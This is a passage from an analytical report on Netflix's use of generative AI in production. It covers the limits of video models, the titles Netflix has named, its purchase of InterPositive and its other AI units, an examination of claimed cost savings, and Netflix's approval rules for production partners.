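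An AI model can also keep a face steady within one clip and change it in the next. Professional editors who assessed AI-generated advertisements for *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (2026) found similar mismatches between shots. In one case, the pupil changed position between two consecutive close-ups of an eye. In another, the camera moved in on a plant, but the movement did not continue into the next shot, of a model's face. A film has far more cuts than an advertisement, so continuity between shots is a greater obstacle for a long generated sequence than for a single repaired or extended shot.

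Small, exact changes also remain difficult. Burgert and colleagues reported that when they tried to turn a dog's head while keeping its body still, other methods often moved the whole animal. One rival method frequently treated an object's movement as camera movement. Their own method did better, but compression probably still limits what any such model can control, since a slight shift in a glance may cover only a few pixels. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that users of Vista4D cannot set how closely it follows the reconstructed scene and how far it relies on patterns from its training.

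Those patterns can work against a director who wants something unusual. In *The Old Man and the Piano*, a Korean short, skin and everyday objects have the texture of fabric. Chen reports that the model kept rendering blood as liquid. The directors eventually got it to produce something like loose cotton fibres.

The physics in edited clips has become more plausible but is still unreliable. Motamed and colleagues had three AI models grade the clips' physics from 0 to 5. VOID ranked first with all three, but its scores were only 3.66, 3.19 and 2.64. It also struggled when the camera was at an unusual angle or too close to the object.

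The published systems generate short clips and are still far below cinema resolution. VOID generates a few seconds at a time. Vista4D works with 49 frames, about two seconds at cinema's 24 frames a second. Lin and colleagues trained it briefly at 1,280 by 720 pixels, but ran all their measurements and the participant study at 672 by 384, about one thirty-second of the pixels in a 3,840 by 2,160 frame. For longer shots, a variant of Vista4D generates the video in chunks and adds the static parts of each to the point cloud, so that later chunks match earlier ones.

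Many shots in a film last only a few seconds, so the limit on length matters less than it may seem. These are research prototypes built on openly available models, and productions may have better tools. Colour depth no longer limits every model. Luma AI announced in September 2025 that its Ray3 model could produce 16-bit files, which have 65,536 levels per colour, but many other models still produce 8-bit video.

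### The titles that Netflix and filmmakers have named

In the July letter, Netflix named *Glory*, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and *The American Experiment* as titles that had used GenAI for "highly complex sequences", such as enhanced crowds, historical battle sequences and "worldbuilding establishing shots". An establishing shot shows the audience where a scene takes place, and "worldbuilding" suggests that the place has changed beyond recognition or never existed.

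Netflix did not say which example came from which title. Its two lists can't be in the same order, because that would pair the historical battles with *Brasil 70*, a series about football. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from each title's subject.

| Title | Generated or altered with AI | Filmed or photographed | Closest category in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta* (2025) | A building collapse | Not disclosed for this sequence | None |
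| *Happy Gilmore 2* (2025) | Younger versions of characters | Not disclosed in detail | None |
| *The American Experiment* (2026) | 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage | Interviews; the rest not disclosed | Battles and establishing shots |
| *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* (2026) | Complex sequences, not specified | Not disclosed | Crowds, perhaps establishing shots |
| *Glory* (2026) | Complex sequences, not specified | Not disclosed | Crowds |
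| *14th* (2026) | Movement in old photographs | The original photographs | None |

*El Eternauta* (*The Eternaut*) is an Argentine science fiction series. On the July 2025 earnings call, Sarandos said that its creators had wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires and that Eyeline had worked with them on the shot. He called it the first GenAI final footage in a Netflix series or film. Lang describes it as an "AI-assisted" effects sequence, which leaves open how much of the picture a model generated. The street in the foreground may have been filmed and the falling building generated, but Netflix is not known to have published a breakdown that separates them.

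Effects artists have traditionally made such scenes with simulation software that calculates how each piece of rubble falls. A video model reproduces the look of a collapse without calculating the forces, which may be enough for a brief shot. It would work less well for a long sequence in which the same debris has to stay in place from one camera angle to the next.

In the same October 2025 letter that mentioned *Billionaires' Bunker*, Netflix said the filmmakers of *Happy Gilmore 2* used GenAI to make characters look younger in the opening flashback. The shots appear in the finished film. Keeping a face consistent is hardest in shots like these, because the audience already knows how the actors looked when they were young.

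Of the three titles in the July letter, only *The American Experiment* has a public figure for how much was made with AI, which is 17 minutes according to Netflix's call transcript. Its online listing describes a five-episode historical documentary about the ideals of America's founders. Martin Sheen voices George Washington (Gerut, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, 2026). More than 60 experts take part, including Mike Pence and Hillary Clinton (The Irish Times, *The American Experiment on Netflix*, 2026). Their interviews are presumably ordinary filmed footage.

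The 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage make up about 7 per cent of the series if episodes average 50 minutes. At 24 frames a second, that is 24,480 frames, or about 500 clips of the length Vista4D handles at once. The makers must have produced many separate shots, used tools that can generate longer ones, or only lightly altered some of the footage.

Battles and establishing shots are the most likely uses of AI, because no footage of the American Revolution exists. The makers could have filmed a few dozen re-enactors and multiplied them, animated old paintings or generated entire scenes from text. Netflix's term "AI-enhanced" covers all of these methods, and the company has not said which ones produced the 17 minutes. The series therefore contains at most 17 minutes of fully generated footage.

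KYMA's *Netflix says about 300 films have utilized AI* (2026) identifies *Brasil 70* as a Brazilian football series and *Glory* as an Indian boxing title. Both sports draw large audiences that are expensive to assemble, so the tools were probably used for crowds. The word "enhanced" also suggests that the productions filmed some real spectators and added more, as in the stadium example. *Brasil 70* is about the national team that won the 1970 World Cup in Mexico, so it may also have needed establishing shots of stadiums and streets as they looked then. Netflix has not said which scenes it meant in either title, how long they last or whether the tools altered any of the principal actors. Lang notes that all three titles in the letter are live action and that Netflix identified no animated productions among the 300.

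Most of what is public about *14th* comes from its director, Ava DuVernay. The documentary, about the US constitutional amendment that guarantees birthright citizenship, came to Netflix on December 4, 2026. Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026) quotes a reviewer who observed that people in the film's once-still photographs now "blink, laugh, and fidget". DuVernay answered that the production had animated public-domain photographs and "didn't use it to fabricate a person" or to imitate anyone's voice. According to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), she also said that the technique brings viewers closer to the period. The outlet's critic disagreed and gave the film a C-minus in *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026).

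DuVernay's description is compatible with a large amount of generated footage. If a photograph is the starting picture for a five-second clip at 24 frames a second, it supplies one frame and the model generates the other 119. The photograph shows a real person's face but not how that person laughed, so the model bases the movement on patterns in its training videos.

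## The AI tools and studios Netflix owns

Netflix productions can use AI tools from many outside companies, but Netflix also owns some. On the July call, Sarandos named InterPositive, which makes post-production software; Eyeline, an effects company; and "our animation lab". He presumably meant INKubator, a new unit that makes animation with GenAI. According to Netflix's transcript, he said they were all working together, but he didn't explain how. He also called it "early days" for InterPositive, which Netflix had owned for only four months, so most of the roughly 300 titles probably used other tools.

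### InterPositive

Ben Affleck, the actor and director, founded InterPositive in Los Angeles in 2022 and kept it out of public view until Netflix announced its purchase on March 5, 2026. He became a senior adviser to Netflix, and InterPositive's whole staff of 16 joined the company, according to Variety India's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive*. The business began as Fin Bone LLC, which applied for several patents on AI filmmaking tools and named Affleck as the inventor, according to Fast Company South Africa's *Inside the acquisition of the Ben Affleck's AI company by Netflix* (2026).

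InterPositive's software learns from two sets of footage. The company filmed the first itself, on a soundstage it ran like a full production. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says this work led to a first model that could keep shots consistent with one another and deal with missing shots, replaced backgrounds and incorrect lighting. The second set is the dailies, the footage from each day of filming, of the production using the tools, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Production Startup*. A crew therefore has to shoot much of its film before the software is useful.

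If an editor finds that nobody filmed a close-up of a letter on a desk, a general video model can generate one, but the desk probably won't match the one in the scene. A model trained on the production's dailies has already processed footage of the real desk from several angles, shot with the production's lenses and lighting.

Affleck's list of jobs includes removing wires from stunts, reframing a shot, shaping the light, enhancing backgrounds and getting "a shot you missed". Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) adds colour adjustment. The amount of the picture the model has to generate varies greatly, from a thin strip of sky or wall when removing a wire to possibly the whole frame for a missed shot.

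Affleck says that the system does not turn a typed request into a movie, that its models focus on "filmmaking techniques — rather than performances", and that built-in restraints leave creative decisions to artists. These are the seller's descriptions, and they do not rule out generated shots. The dailies are also full of performances, and a missed shot may well have an actor in it. Netflix's announcement does not explain what the restraints are or whether the software would block a request to generate that actor.

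Affleck says in Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) that the tools remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in the way of filmmaking. People are employed to do much of that work, and in The Next Web's (2026) interpretation, Netflix released a video with the announcement to answer questions about automation before they were raised.

Netflix plans to offer the tools to its creative partners and does not intend to sell them, according to Variety India. On the April earnings call, Sarandos said that filmmakers who had spent time with the tools were interested and that adoption was gaining momentum. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) does not give the number of users, and Sarandos did not name a title made with InterPositive in April or July.

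### What Netflix paid for InterPositive

Netflix did not disclose the terms when it announced the deal. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck's AI* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the price could reach $600 million. They said the cash price was lower and the owners would receive more if the company met certain performance targets.

Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, discloses that the company completed an acquisition in March for about $587 million in cash, but does not name the business. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) names InterPositive as an acquisition made that quarter, and the accounts attached to it show that Netflix spent $585.7 million on acquisitions in the whole period. That total is too little for a second large purchase as well, so the $587 million is almost certainly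 the price of InterPositive. SentiSense's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million* slightly overstates the evidence by treating the filing as confirmation, since the link depends on combining the two documents.

The size of any performance payments is unclear from the filing. If $600 million was the most Netflix could pay, only about $13 million was left for them. But accounting rules often treat payments to sellers who must stay on as employees as wages, not as part of the purchase price. Spence Neumann, the finance chief, said in April that Netflix's 2026 forecast had included $275 million of acquisition-related costs, some of them for InterPositive. He did not say how much, so the full cost of the deal may be higher than $587 million.

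The price comes to about $37 million per employee, which is hard to justify unless Netflix expects to use the technology on a large share of its titles.

### Eyeline

Netflix entered the effects business through Scanline VFX, a company founded in Munich, which Netflix agreed to buy in 2021. Scanline had a virtual production arm called Eyeline Studios. Gerut reports that Netflix consolidated its effects and production operations under the Eyeline name in 2025.

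Virtual production brings digital images onto the set. For example, actors may perform in front of a large LED wall showing a computer-generated landscape, so the director sees the combined picture during filming. Crews also record performers with many cameras at once, which lets artists later show them from angles no ordinary camera covered.

InterPositive supplies software, while Eyeline's artists can work on the shots themselves, as they did for *El Eternauta*. Because Netflix owns Eyeline, it can see directly how long an effects shot takes and what it costs, instead of inferring this from vendors' bids and reports. Independent effects companies also have to compete with Eyeline for Netflix's work. Netflix has not said how many of the 300 titles used Eyeline.

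### INKubator and the dispute over animation

Netflix started INKubator, or INK, in March 2026, the same month as the InterPositive deal. Its head, Serrena Iyer, previously led strategy and operations at DreamWorks Animation, according to Automaton's *Netflix is launching a new animation studio specializing in generative AI*. Netflix did not announce the unit, and reporters learned about it from job listings.

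In May, Cartoon Brew quoted a listing that described INKubator as a "next-generation, creative-led, GenAI-native animation studio". "GenAI-native" suggests that the studio is designing its whole process around generative models instead of adding them to an existing one. INKubator was to begin with shorts and specials. The listing for a head of technology mentioned future work on several productions at once and on "longer-form content".

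Other listings show that the unit still wants people who can draw and light a scene. One sought a visual development artist to design and paint characters and environments, from the first story ideas to final delivery. The listing for *Head of Cinematography, Layout* sought someone to oversee the cinematic style of work meant to reach feature quality. The *CG Artist, Experimental* job could be done in Los Angeles or Vancouver, and a junior version was aimed at recent graduates.

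After Cartoon Brew published its report, Netflix told the outlet that it was launching an "artist-led animation incubator" to develop new stories from its existing properties. Artists there would try new tools "alongside traditional animation creative practices". Films made at Netflix Animation Studios, its main animation studio, would continue to use traditional techniques.

This response softened the language of the listings but did not withdraw anything in them. The assurance applies to a different studio, so Netflix can honor it and still build everything the listings describe. The assurance mentions films, not series, and does not cover animation that Netflix commissions from outside companies. Netflix also did not define "traditional" techniques. Most big animated films have been computer-generated for decades, and a studio could use GenAI for early concept art and still describe its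 animation as traditional.

Lang suggested in July that the figure of 300 titles might make some people sceptical of the assurance, but the figure is weak evidence either way because all 300 could be live action. Netflix's record is a better reason for doubt. Its Japanese office drew criticism for the AI-generated imagery in *The Dog & The Boy*, a 2023 short it promoted as an experiment in response to labour shortages in the anime industry. Cartoon Brew also noted that the listings seemed to contradict the cautious tone of Netflix's 2025 guidance for productions, though they did not directly conflict with the guidance itself.

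Neither Cartoon Brew's May report nor Lang's July report names a finished INKubator film. The unit was only about four months old in July, so the lack of a release is weak evidence about whether its methods work.

### Why own the tools

On the April call, Greg Peters gave two conditions for developing AI in-house. Netflix should have unusual data on a large scale and a large business process where it can apply the results. He counted content production as one such process.

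The data argument for owning AI tools is strongest for those like InterPositive's, which train a custom model on a production's dailies. Dailies reveal the plot of an unreleased film and contain every take, including ones the actors may not want seen. To use an outside service, a production would have to send this footage to another company, which might also work for Netflix's competitors, and rely on a contract to prevent misuse. With its own software, Netflix can keep the footage on the system its crews already use to upload it, although its rules and performers' contracts may still limit how it uses the footage.

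Ownership can also reduce legal risk. Many video models were trained on material without its owners' permission, and a studio that uses their output may end up in a copyright dispute. InterPositive filmed its own dataset, which avoids that problem if the company used no other training data. Affleck describes the datasets as "deliberately smaller", and developers with little data often start from a model someone else has trained, as Netflix's own researchers did when they adapted CogVideoX. If InterPositive did the same, its model would also depend on training data that Netflix does not control. Neither Netflix's announcement nor Fast Company South Africa's account mentions or rules out an outside base model.

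Renting an AI tool has a legal advantage over building one, because a customer can ask the supplier to cover the cost of copyright claims. Netflix already promises to compensate some business partners for intellectual property claims by third parties, so it could have to pay under those contracts if a fault in its own software led to a claim.

Netflix's large budget makes the $587 million purchase price easier to recover. The company spends about $20 billion a year in cash on content, so a lasting saving of 1 per cent would be worth $200 million a year and would cover the price in about three years, before salaries and computing costs. A studio that spends $1 billion a year would need to save 20 per cent to do the same. Because Netflix has decided not to sell the tools, the savings have to come from its own productions.

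The last advantage is faster development. When an editor finds a fault in a rented tool, the supplier has to weigh the request for a fix against those from all its other customers, most of whom may make advertisements or social media clips. Netflix can assign its own engineers to a particular production's needs and connect the tools to the systems that already handle its footage. The *Form 10-Q* shows that Netflix spent $960 million on technology and development in the first quarter, although that sum also covers its recommendation system and the rest of the service.

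### Why owned tools may fall behind

Outside video models are improving quickly, and their makers can spread the cost of training over customers in many industries. InterPositive had 16 employees when Netflix bought it. Netflix could also replace a rented model when a better one appears, but having paid $587 million for InterPositive, it has a reason to keep using that company's model even after filmmakers would prefer something else.

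Recent history supports this concern. Luma AI announced Ray3, which produces 16-bit files, only about a year after CogVideoX appeared. The distorted shapes in VOID's output suggest that better controls cannot fully make up for a weak base model.

Production companies may also find a tool that Netflix owns inconvenient. A company that makes one series for Netflix and the next for a competitor would have to train its staff on software it cannot use for the second series, whereas it could use a rented tool for both.

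The risk to Netflix depends on which parts of InterPositive's system are hard to replace. The soundstage footage, the method of training on dailies and the controls designed for cinematographers could stay useful for years, because cameras and sets change slowly. If Netflix can use them with a new base model every year or so, it can benefit from outside progress instead of competing with it. But a base model from another company would bring back the questions about training data that InterPositive meant to avoid by using its own footage.

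Netflix owns AI tools but also lets its partners use outside ones within its rules. Sarandos presented InterPositive as one source of tools among several. Filmmakers can compare it with rented models on the same shots. If they stop choosing it, Netflix will have overpaid for it, but its productions will still be able to use the better tool.

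## What is known about cost and speed savings

Netflix has given figures for savings from GenAI on two pieces of footage, a building collapse in *El Eternauta* and 17 minutes of *The American Experiment*. In its July letter, Netflix also wrote that the tools produce better work faster and "at a lower cost than traditional methods", but gave no figure. The director Kang Yun-sung made the largest claim in Busan, which was about a whole film. Neither Netflix nor Kang is known to have published a budget or working hours to support these figures.

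| Title | Claimed saving | Compared with | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta* (2025) | One sequence finished ten times faster | Traditional effects tools | Netflix, method not disclosed |
| *The American Experiment* (2026) | 17 minutes made twice as fast and at half the cost | "Previous options", not defined | Netflix, method not disclosed |
| *The Gulf of Aden* (upcoming) | Around 40 per cent of the film's cost | Presumably the same film made without AI | Kang's production, to raise finance |

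### What the two Netflix figures measure

Sarandos gave the *El Eternauta* figure on the July 2025 earnings call and added that the series could not have afforded the sequence by conventional means. Nobody made the collapse both with and without AI, so the conventional time is an estimate. An effects vendor's advance bid for the same collapse, or the records of a similar one, would be a reasonable basis for it, while a supervisor's guess after the event would be much weaker. Netflix has not said how it made the estimate.

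It is also unclear what Netflix timed. If a sequence would have taken four artists 100 working days with older tools and took 20 artists ten days with GenAI, it was ready ten times sooner, but the labour only halved, from 400 artist-days to 200. The result would change again if Netflix counted the weeks artists spent testing the tools before starting the sequence.

The figure for *The American Experiment* is more useful because it includes cost, but its baseline is vaguer. According to the transcript, Sarandos said that the 17 minutes "were produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options" (Netflix's wording does not include an example of such an option). A production can show a 1770s battle by using CGI, hiring re-enactors and horses, or moving a camera slowly across an old painting. These options differ enormously in price, so footage that costs half as much as CGI could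 still cost many times more than filming a painting.

The claimed cost and speed savings may also be the same saving. Most of the cost of effects work is artists' time, so a team that finishes in half the time will cost roughly half as much. Multiplying the two to get a fourfold gain would count the same hours twice.

Netflix has not said whether the halved cost includes the AI tools. A production's budget would normally include a subscription to an outside video model, but Netflix may count the cost of developing its own software as technology spending. In that case, the production's budget could understate its full cost.

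The 2025 figure of ten times faster is for one short sequence, and the 2026 figure of twice as fast is for 17 minutes of a documentary. Netflix may also have calculated them differently, so the drop does not mean that the tools got worse.

### Why a saving on one sequence is not a saving on a whole title

Most of a film's budget goes on things other than effects, such as the cast, the crew, sets, travel, equipment and music. A saving on effects therefore shrinks when it is measured against the whole. As an illustration with invented figures, take a title on which effects are 20 per cent of the budget. GenAI handles half of the effects work and does it at half the cost. The saving is

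0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

or 5 per cent of the budget. The "half the cost" in this example is as large as the one Sarandos reported, yet 95 per cent of the spending remains.

The table varies the three assumptions.

| Effects as a share of the budget | Share of effects work done with GenAI | Cost reduction on that work | Saving on the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
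| 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

If effects make up 20 per cent of a film's budget, even getting them for free would save only 20 per cent. To save 40 per cent through effects alone, a film would have to spend most of its budget on them, or spend half and cut that spending by 80 per cent.

Similarly, finishing a sequence faster shortens the schedule only when that sequence is holding up the rest of the work. A series might have 30 weeks of post-production, with artists working on a collapse sequence from week 5 to week 15. If they finish it in one week, they can move on to other shots, but the series will not be delivered any earlier if the sound mix still takes until week 30.

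### The 40 per cent on *The Gulf of Aden*

ANMTV reported that Kang's film is about military operations at sea and that its test video was made entirely with AI. The A.V. Club quotes Kang as saying that his team calculated the saving "for financing" and that "it came to a reduction of around 40 percent". He said the saving was "not just from replacing CG and VFX", because a streamlined shoot had also cut the production time.

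If effects were 30 per cent of the conventional budget and GenAI halved their cost, the saving would be 15 per cent. To reach 40 per cent, the rest of the budget, including the shoot, would have to shrink by more than a third. That is a large cut, but it is possible for this kind of film. Shooting on open water requires ships, safety crews and days of waiting for the weather, and a production can avoid much of that by filming its actors in a studio and generating the sea. The 40 per cent would then be the difference in cost between two ways of making this kind of film, and a poor guide to what GenAI would save on a courtroom drama.

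The calculation by Kang's team also deserves some caution because it was made to raise money. A lower budget is easier to finance, which gives filmmakers a reason to be optimistic about costs, although they also need to be realistic because they have to finish the film with whatever they raise. Neither report of the panel gives the two budgets that the team compared, and the final cost of an unreleased film can still change.

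In an Edaily interview published a week after the panel, *강윤성 감독 "AI 기술? 천지차이로 달라져…올해 기점 될 것"* (2026), Kang said the AI available for *The Gulf of Aden* was beyond comparison with what he had used on *Run to the West* the year before. A savings estimate made early in financing could therefore be out of date by the time effects work starts, and the actual saving could be larger.

### Evidence from outside Netflix

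There is little independent evidence of how GenAI affects the cost of visual effects. No outside organization is known to have audited the savings on a Netflix title or compared the cost of the same professional shots with and without GenAI. Most of the other public figures come from Korean filmmakers and companies describing their own projects.

CJ ENM, a large Korean entertainment company, made *Apartment* by filming real actors and generating everything else. Sports Kyunghyang's *“Production costs are one-fifth”…CJ ENM, ushers in a new future* (2026) gives the figure in its headline. If it means one-fifth of the cost of a conventional version of the film, the saving is 80 per cent, twice what Kang expects. At the film's presentation, a speaker said that generating a monster with AI costs almost the same as generating a scene of someone drinking coffee. With CGI, the monster would take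 far more work. The cost of a generated clip depends mainly on its length, its resolution and the number of attempts.

Using GenAI can take many attempts. *Steelay*, a 90-minute science fiction film that opened in Korea in October 2026, is unusual because its budget and schedule are public. *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films* (Baek, 2026) reports that the film cost less than about 1 billion won ($750,000) and took six months, and that the team discarded roughly 13,000 options. If the average shot lasts four seconds, the film has 1,350 shots, and the team had to review and discard nearly ten options for each one it kept. *AI는 영화를 어떻게 바꾸었나* (조, 2026), a feature in the magazine Cine21, likewise warns that the cost of using GenAI varies, and that cost reduction alone is too narrow a measure of its value.

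The the budget of *Steelay* is known, but there is no figure for what it would have cost without AI. Park Sin-woo, who made the short with the rooftop fight, estimated that a live-action version could have cost 5 to 10 billion won, according to Chen, but he did not say what he actually spent. His estimate is at least five times the budget of *Steelay*. An independent director would have had little chance of raising that much, so the difference between the estimate and Park's actual spending is not a real saving.

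Low budgets can also have causes other than AI. Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including ‘Train To Busan’ Director Turn to AI* (2025) describes directors, including Kang, who turned to very small budgets and AI as rising costs and weak box office returns strained the industry. A film made with a tiny crew, few locations and AI will be cheap, but its total cost doesn't show how much each saved.

Together, these cases make it likely that GenAI can greatly cut the cost of spectacular images. They are much weaker evidence for any particular percentage saved, and almost none involve the kind of production Netflix spends most of its money on.

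### Shots that a production would otherwise have cut

Separately from cost savings, Netflix wrote in the letter that "in some cases" productions would have had to leave out key shots and sequences without GenAI. On the call the same day, Sarandos said this was true in "many of the cases", because the productions could not have afforded the shots or finished them in time. Lee made the same point in Busan, and ANMTV reports that his example was *Glory*, which combined effects and generative tools to show large crowds.

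The claim is plausible. 조 describes a similar case outside Netflix, in which a Korean television drama needed a shot of a lion. No company in Korea could obtain a digital lion and finish the shot in time, so the AI laboratory of the effects company Westworld developed a way to do it.

A shot that exists only because of GenAI adds to the budget, even if it is made at half the conventional cost. For example, suppose a documentary series costs 100 units without battle scenes, and that battle scenes would add 10 if made conventionally or 5 if made with GenAI. If the producers would have paid for the conventional scenes, GenAI cuts the total from 110 to 105. If they would have gone without battle scenes, it raises the total from 100 to 105. If they would have used narration over old paintings at a cost of 2, it raises the total from 102 to 105.

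Sarandos said the AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* had expanded the scope of the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". By that account, the makers would not have bought a conventional version of at least some of the footage, so the AI version added to their costs even at half the price. The larger scope is worth something to Netflix and perhaps to viewers, but the series was probably no cheaper than it would have been without the footage. The same applies to the *El Eternauta* sequence, which Sarandos said the show could not have paid for conventionally.

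He did not say how many of the roughly 300 titles used GenAI to replace work they would otherwise have paid for, so a total saving cannot be calculated from his examples.

### Savings and the $20 billion content budget

The $20 billion figure comes from a question the analyst Sean Diffley asked on the July call, and Sarandos did not dispute it. Gerut reports that Netflix spent $16.2 billion on content in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and could spend up to $20 billion in 2026. Spending $20 billion would be a 17 per cent increase over 2025, but Netflix forecasts that content expense will grow by about 10 per cent.

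The $20 billion is cash spent during the year, whereas the 10 per cent refers to amortization, which spreads the cost of a title over the period in which Netflix expects people to watch it. Netflix expects to spend about 1.1 times as much cash as it records in amortization in 2026, so $20 billion in cash corresponds to an amortization expense of about $18 billion.

Spending is rising on either measure in the year GenAI reached some 300 titles. Sarandos said content expense had grown by an average of 8 per cent a year over the past five years and 14 per cent over the past decade. The tools may still be saving money, because Netflix is also buying more programming, including live events. If the 5 per cent saving from the worked example applied to the entire $20 billion, it would be $1 billion, about a third of the increase in cash spending over 2025. The true figure would almost certainly be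 lower, since the budget also pays for live sport, licensed programmes and other titles with few effects.

Diffley also asked whether Netflix was more likely to put any savings into more content and better pay for talent. Sarandos answered that they "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", but did not address pay. His expectation fits the rest of the July results, in which Netflix left its forecast for the 2026 operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) at 31.5 per cent. If GenAI was saving large sums, Netflix had already included them in its plans or was spending them elsewhere.

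Reinvestment also makes the savings hard to see from outside. A company that saves $500 million on effects and spends it on more series reports the same total spending as one that saved nothing, but it gets more or better programmes for the money. Viewing hours are a poor measure of that gain. People watched 2 per cent more hours of Netflix in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, far less than the growth in content expense, but live events take a much larger share of spending than of viewing. Amortization also delays when savings appear in the accounts. A film that saves money on effects in late 2026 may not come out until 2027, and most of its cost will enter the accounts after that.

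Netflix could provide much better evidence without revealing any title's budget. It could use the effects reports it already collects to publish the average cost of comparable shots made with and without GenAI, including failed attempts and the price of the tools. Those averages would show how much GenAI saves on the work it replaces. Netflix would also have to say how many of the GenAI shots its productions would have made without the technology.

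## The rules Netflix sets for productions

Netflix expects production companies to report any planned use of GenAI, whether or not it saves money. Netflix explains this in *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, a page on its help site for production partners. The page was online by August 23, 2025, the month after Sarandos announced the use of GenAI in *El Eternauta*.

Netflix does not seem to have changed the rules since then. In November 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quoted the five main principles in their original wording. Marketing-Interactive published *Netflix sets guardrails for AI use in content production* in June 2026, after Greg Peters spoke to journalists in Japan. The article quotes the reporting requirement in its 2025 wording. It omits the principle that generated material should be temporary, but it covers only some of the rules, so the omission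 is weak evidence of a change. Netflix has apparently not published a version number or a list of revisions.

### The five principles

Netflix asks partners to check each planned use against five principles. One is that the output should not copy recognisable features of material the production has no right to use. An image model can produce something very close to a picture in its training data, and the artist using it may not notice. In the United States a studio can infringe copyright without intending to, so it could still be sued.

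Partners need permission for more than exact copies. Netflix's examples include asking an AI tool for an image inspired by Steve McCurry's photograph *Afghan Girl* or for a character with Meryl Streep's nose. Copyright does not cover an actor's nose, but other laws may restrict the commercial use of a person's likeness. Partners also have to clear the rights before they train a model on another artist's past work.

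Netflix also wants tools that do not store production material, reuse it or train on it. A script pasted into a public chatbot may stay on the supplier's servers, where a breach could expose the plot. If the supplier trains on the script, parts of it could turn up in other customers' results. Partners therefore need explicit approval before entering unreleased Netflix material, or personal details of the cast and crew, into any tool. Read literally, the principle also applies to InterPositive's software, which trains on a production's dailies, so a production would need Netflix's approval to use it unless Netflix has already approved it for productions in general.

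Netflix also asks productions to use a secure business version of a tool where possible. Suppliers often offer the same model on different terms, so a free account may allow training on customers' files while a business account forbids it. Netflix's agreements with some suppliers prevent them from capturing, training on or reselling what its productions enter. A partner using a tool without such an agreement has to read the terms itself, and Netflix warns that choosing the wrong licence tier can compromise confidentiality.

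For finished films, the most important principle is that generated material should be temporary. A sketch that only the crew sees is unlikely to mislead viewers or prompt a claim from another artist. The same picture on screen could do both, and Netflix might not own it. Netflix reviews uses that depart from a principle rather than automatically refusing them. According to the same page, generated material in final deliverables needs written approval. Tubefilter (2025) treated the principle as a ban and objected that Netflix used generated footage in finished work while forbidding its partners to do so.

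Under the remaining principle, productions need consent before using GenAI to replace or create a performance, or to do work covered by a union contract. An altered performance can make actors appear to say things they never agreed to say, and it can damage their reputations.

### From notice to written approval

A partner whose plan satisfies all five principles may only have to tell its Netflix contact about it. If the plan doesn't satisfy one of them, or the partner isn't sure, the partner has to ask the contact for guidance and may need written approval. Netflix calls this escalation.

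The page ends with a chart of common cases. IP Carrier's blog post *AI Might be a Threat that Computer-Generated Graphics Have Not Been* (2025) reproduces the chart in full.

| Proposed use of GenAI | Netflix's instruction |
|---|---|
| Mood boards and reference images | Low risk; probably no escalation if the use follows the principles |
| Background items on camera, such as signs and posters | Use judgment; escalate if the item matters to the story |
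| Final character designs or key visuals | Escalate |
| Changing a performer's age or making a synthetic voice | Escalate for consent and legal review |
| Training on material the production does not own | Escalate |
| Using Netflix's own material | Escalate if the tool is outside Netflix's secure systems |

The rules are inconsistent about small background items. A poster on a café wall is part of the final footage, so it should need written approval, but the chart leaves it to the crew's judgment. Cartoon Brew's summary of the rules lists background items both among the uses that may need little oversight and among those that always need approval. It is safest to report the poster early and wait for an answer. The rules are clearer about prominent items, such as a letter that a character reads aloud. The art department can use GenAI to explore designs for the letter, but the final version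 should have meaningful human input and go through legal review.

Netflix decides whether to approve a request, but it is unclear who within the company has the final say. The contact receives requests, and Netflix's lawyers review the more sensitive ones. Netflix has apparently not published a deadline for answering or a way to appeal a refusal.

If an effects company combines several AI tools, each step has to meet Netflix's standards for data, consent and content. In the stadium shot described earlier, the standards would apply to the software that enlarges the picture as well as the model that generates the crowd.

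### A mood board, a crowd and an altered performance

Suppose a production designer uses a secure tool to generate a picture of a 1970s kitchen for a mood board, and the prompt doesn't refer to any artist or existing photograph. Telling the Netflix contact should be enough, because the picture is temporary and contains no performer. But the designer would need approval to upload script pages to an outside chatbot for ideas.

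Netflix requires written approval before a production uses GenAI to generate a fictional setting that is central to the story. This rule can cover an image made only for planning, because the image becomes the final design if builders copy it closely. The rule would apply to the underground shelter in *Billionaires' Bunker*, for example, if the builders closely followed the producers' generated images.

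A generated crowd behind filmed actors needs written approval because it appears in the final footage. The vendor also has to put unreleased footage of an actor into the model, and Netflix wants to review that even when the tool is secure. There may be a labour question, since the production might otherwise have hired more extras. If the artist fills the stand by copying the 50 extras who were filmed, some of the copies may be recognisable. Netflix counts a recognisable likeness of an identifiable performer in a scene they did not play as a digital replica, so the recognisable extras would have to consent.

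A director who decides after filming that a character should confess might want software to change the actor's mouth to fit a new line. Netflix gives this technique, called visual ADR, as an example of a significant alteration to a performance. The production needs Netflix's written approval and, in general, the actor's consent, which Netflix cannot give on the actor's behalf.

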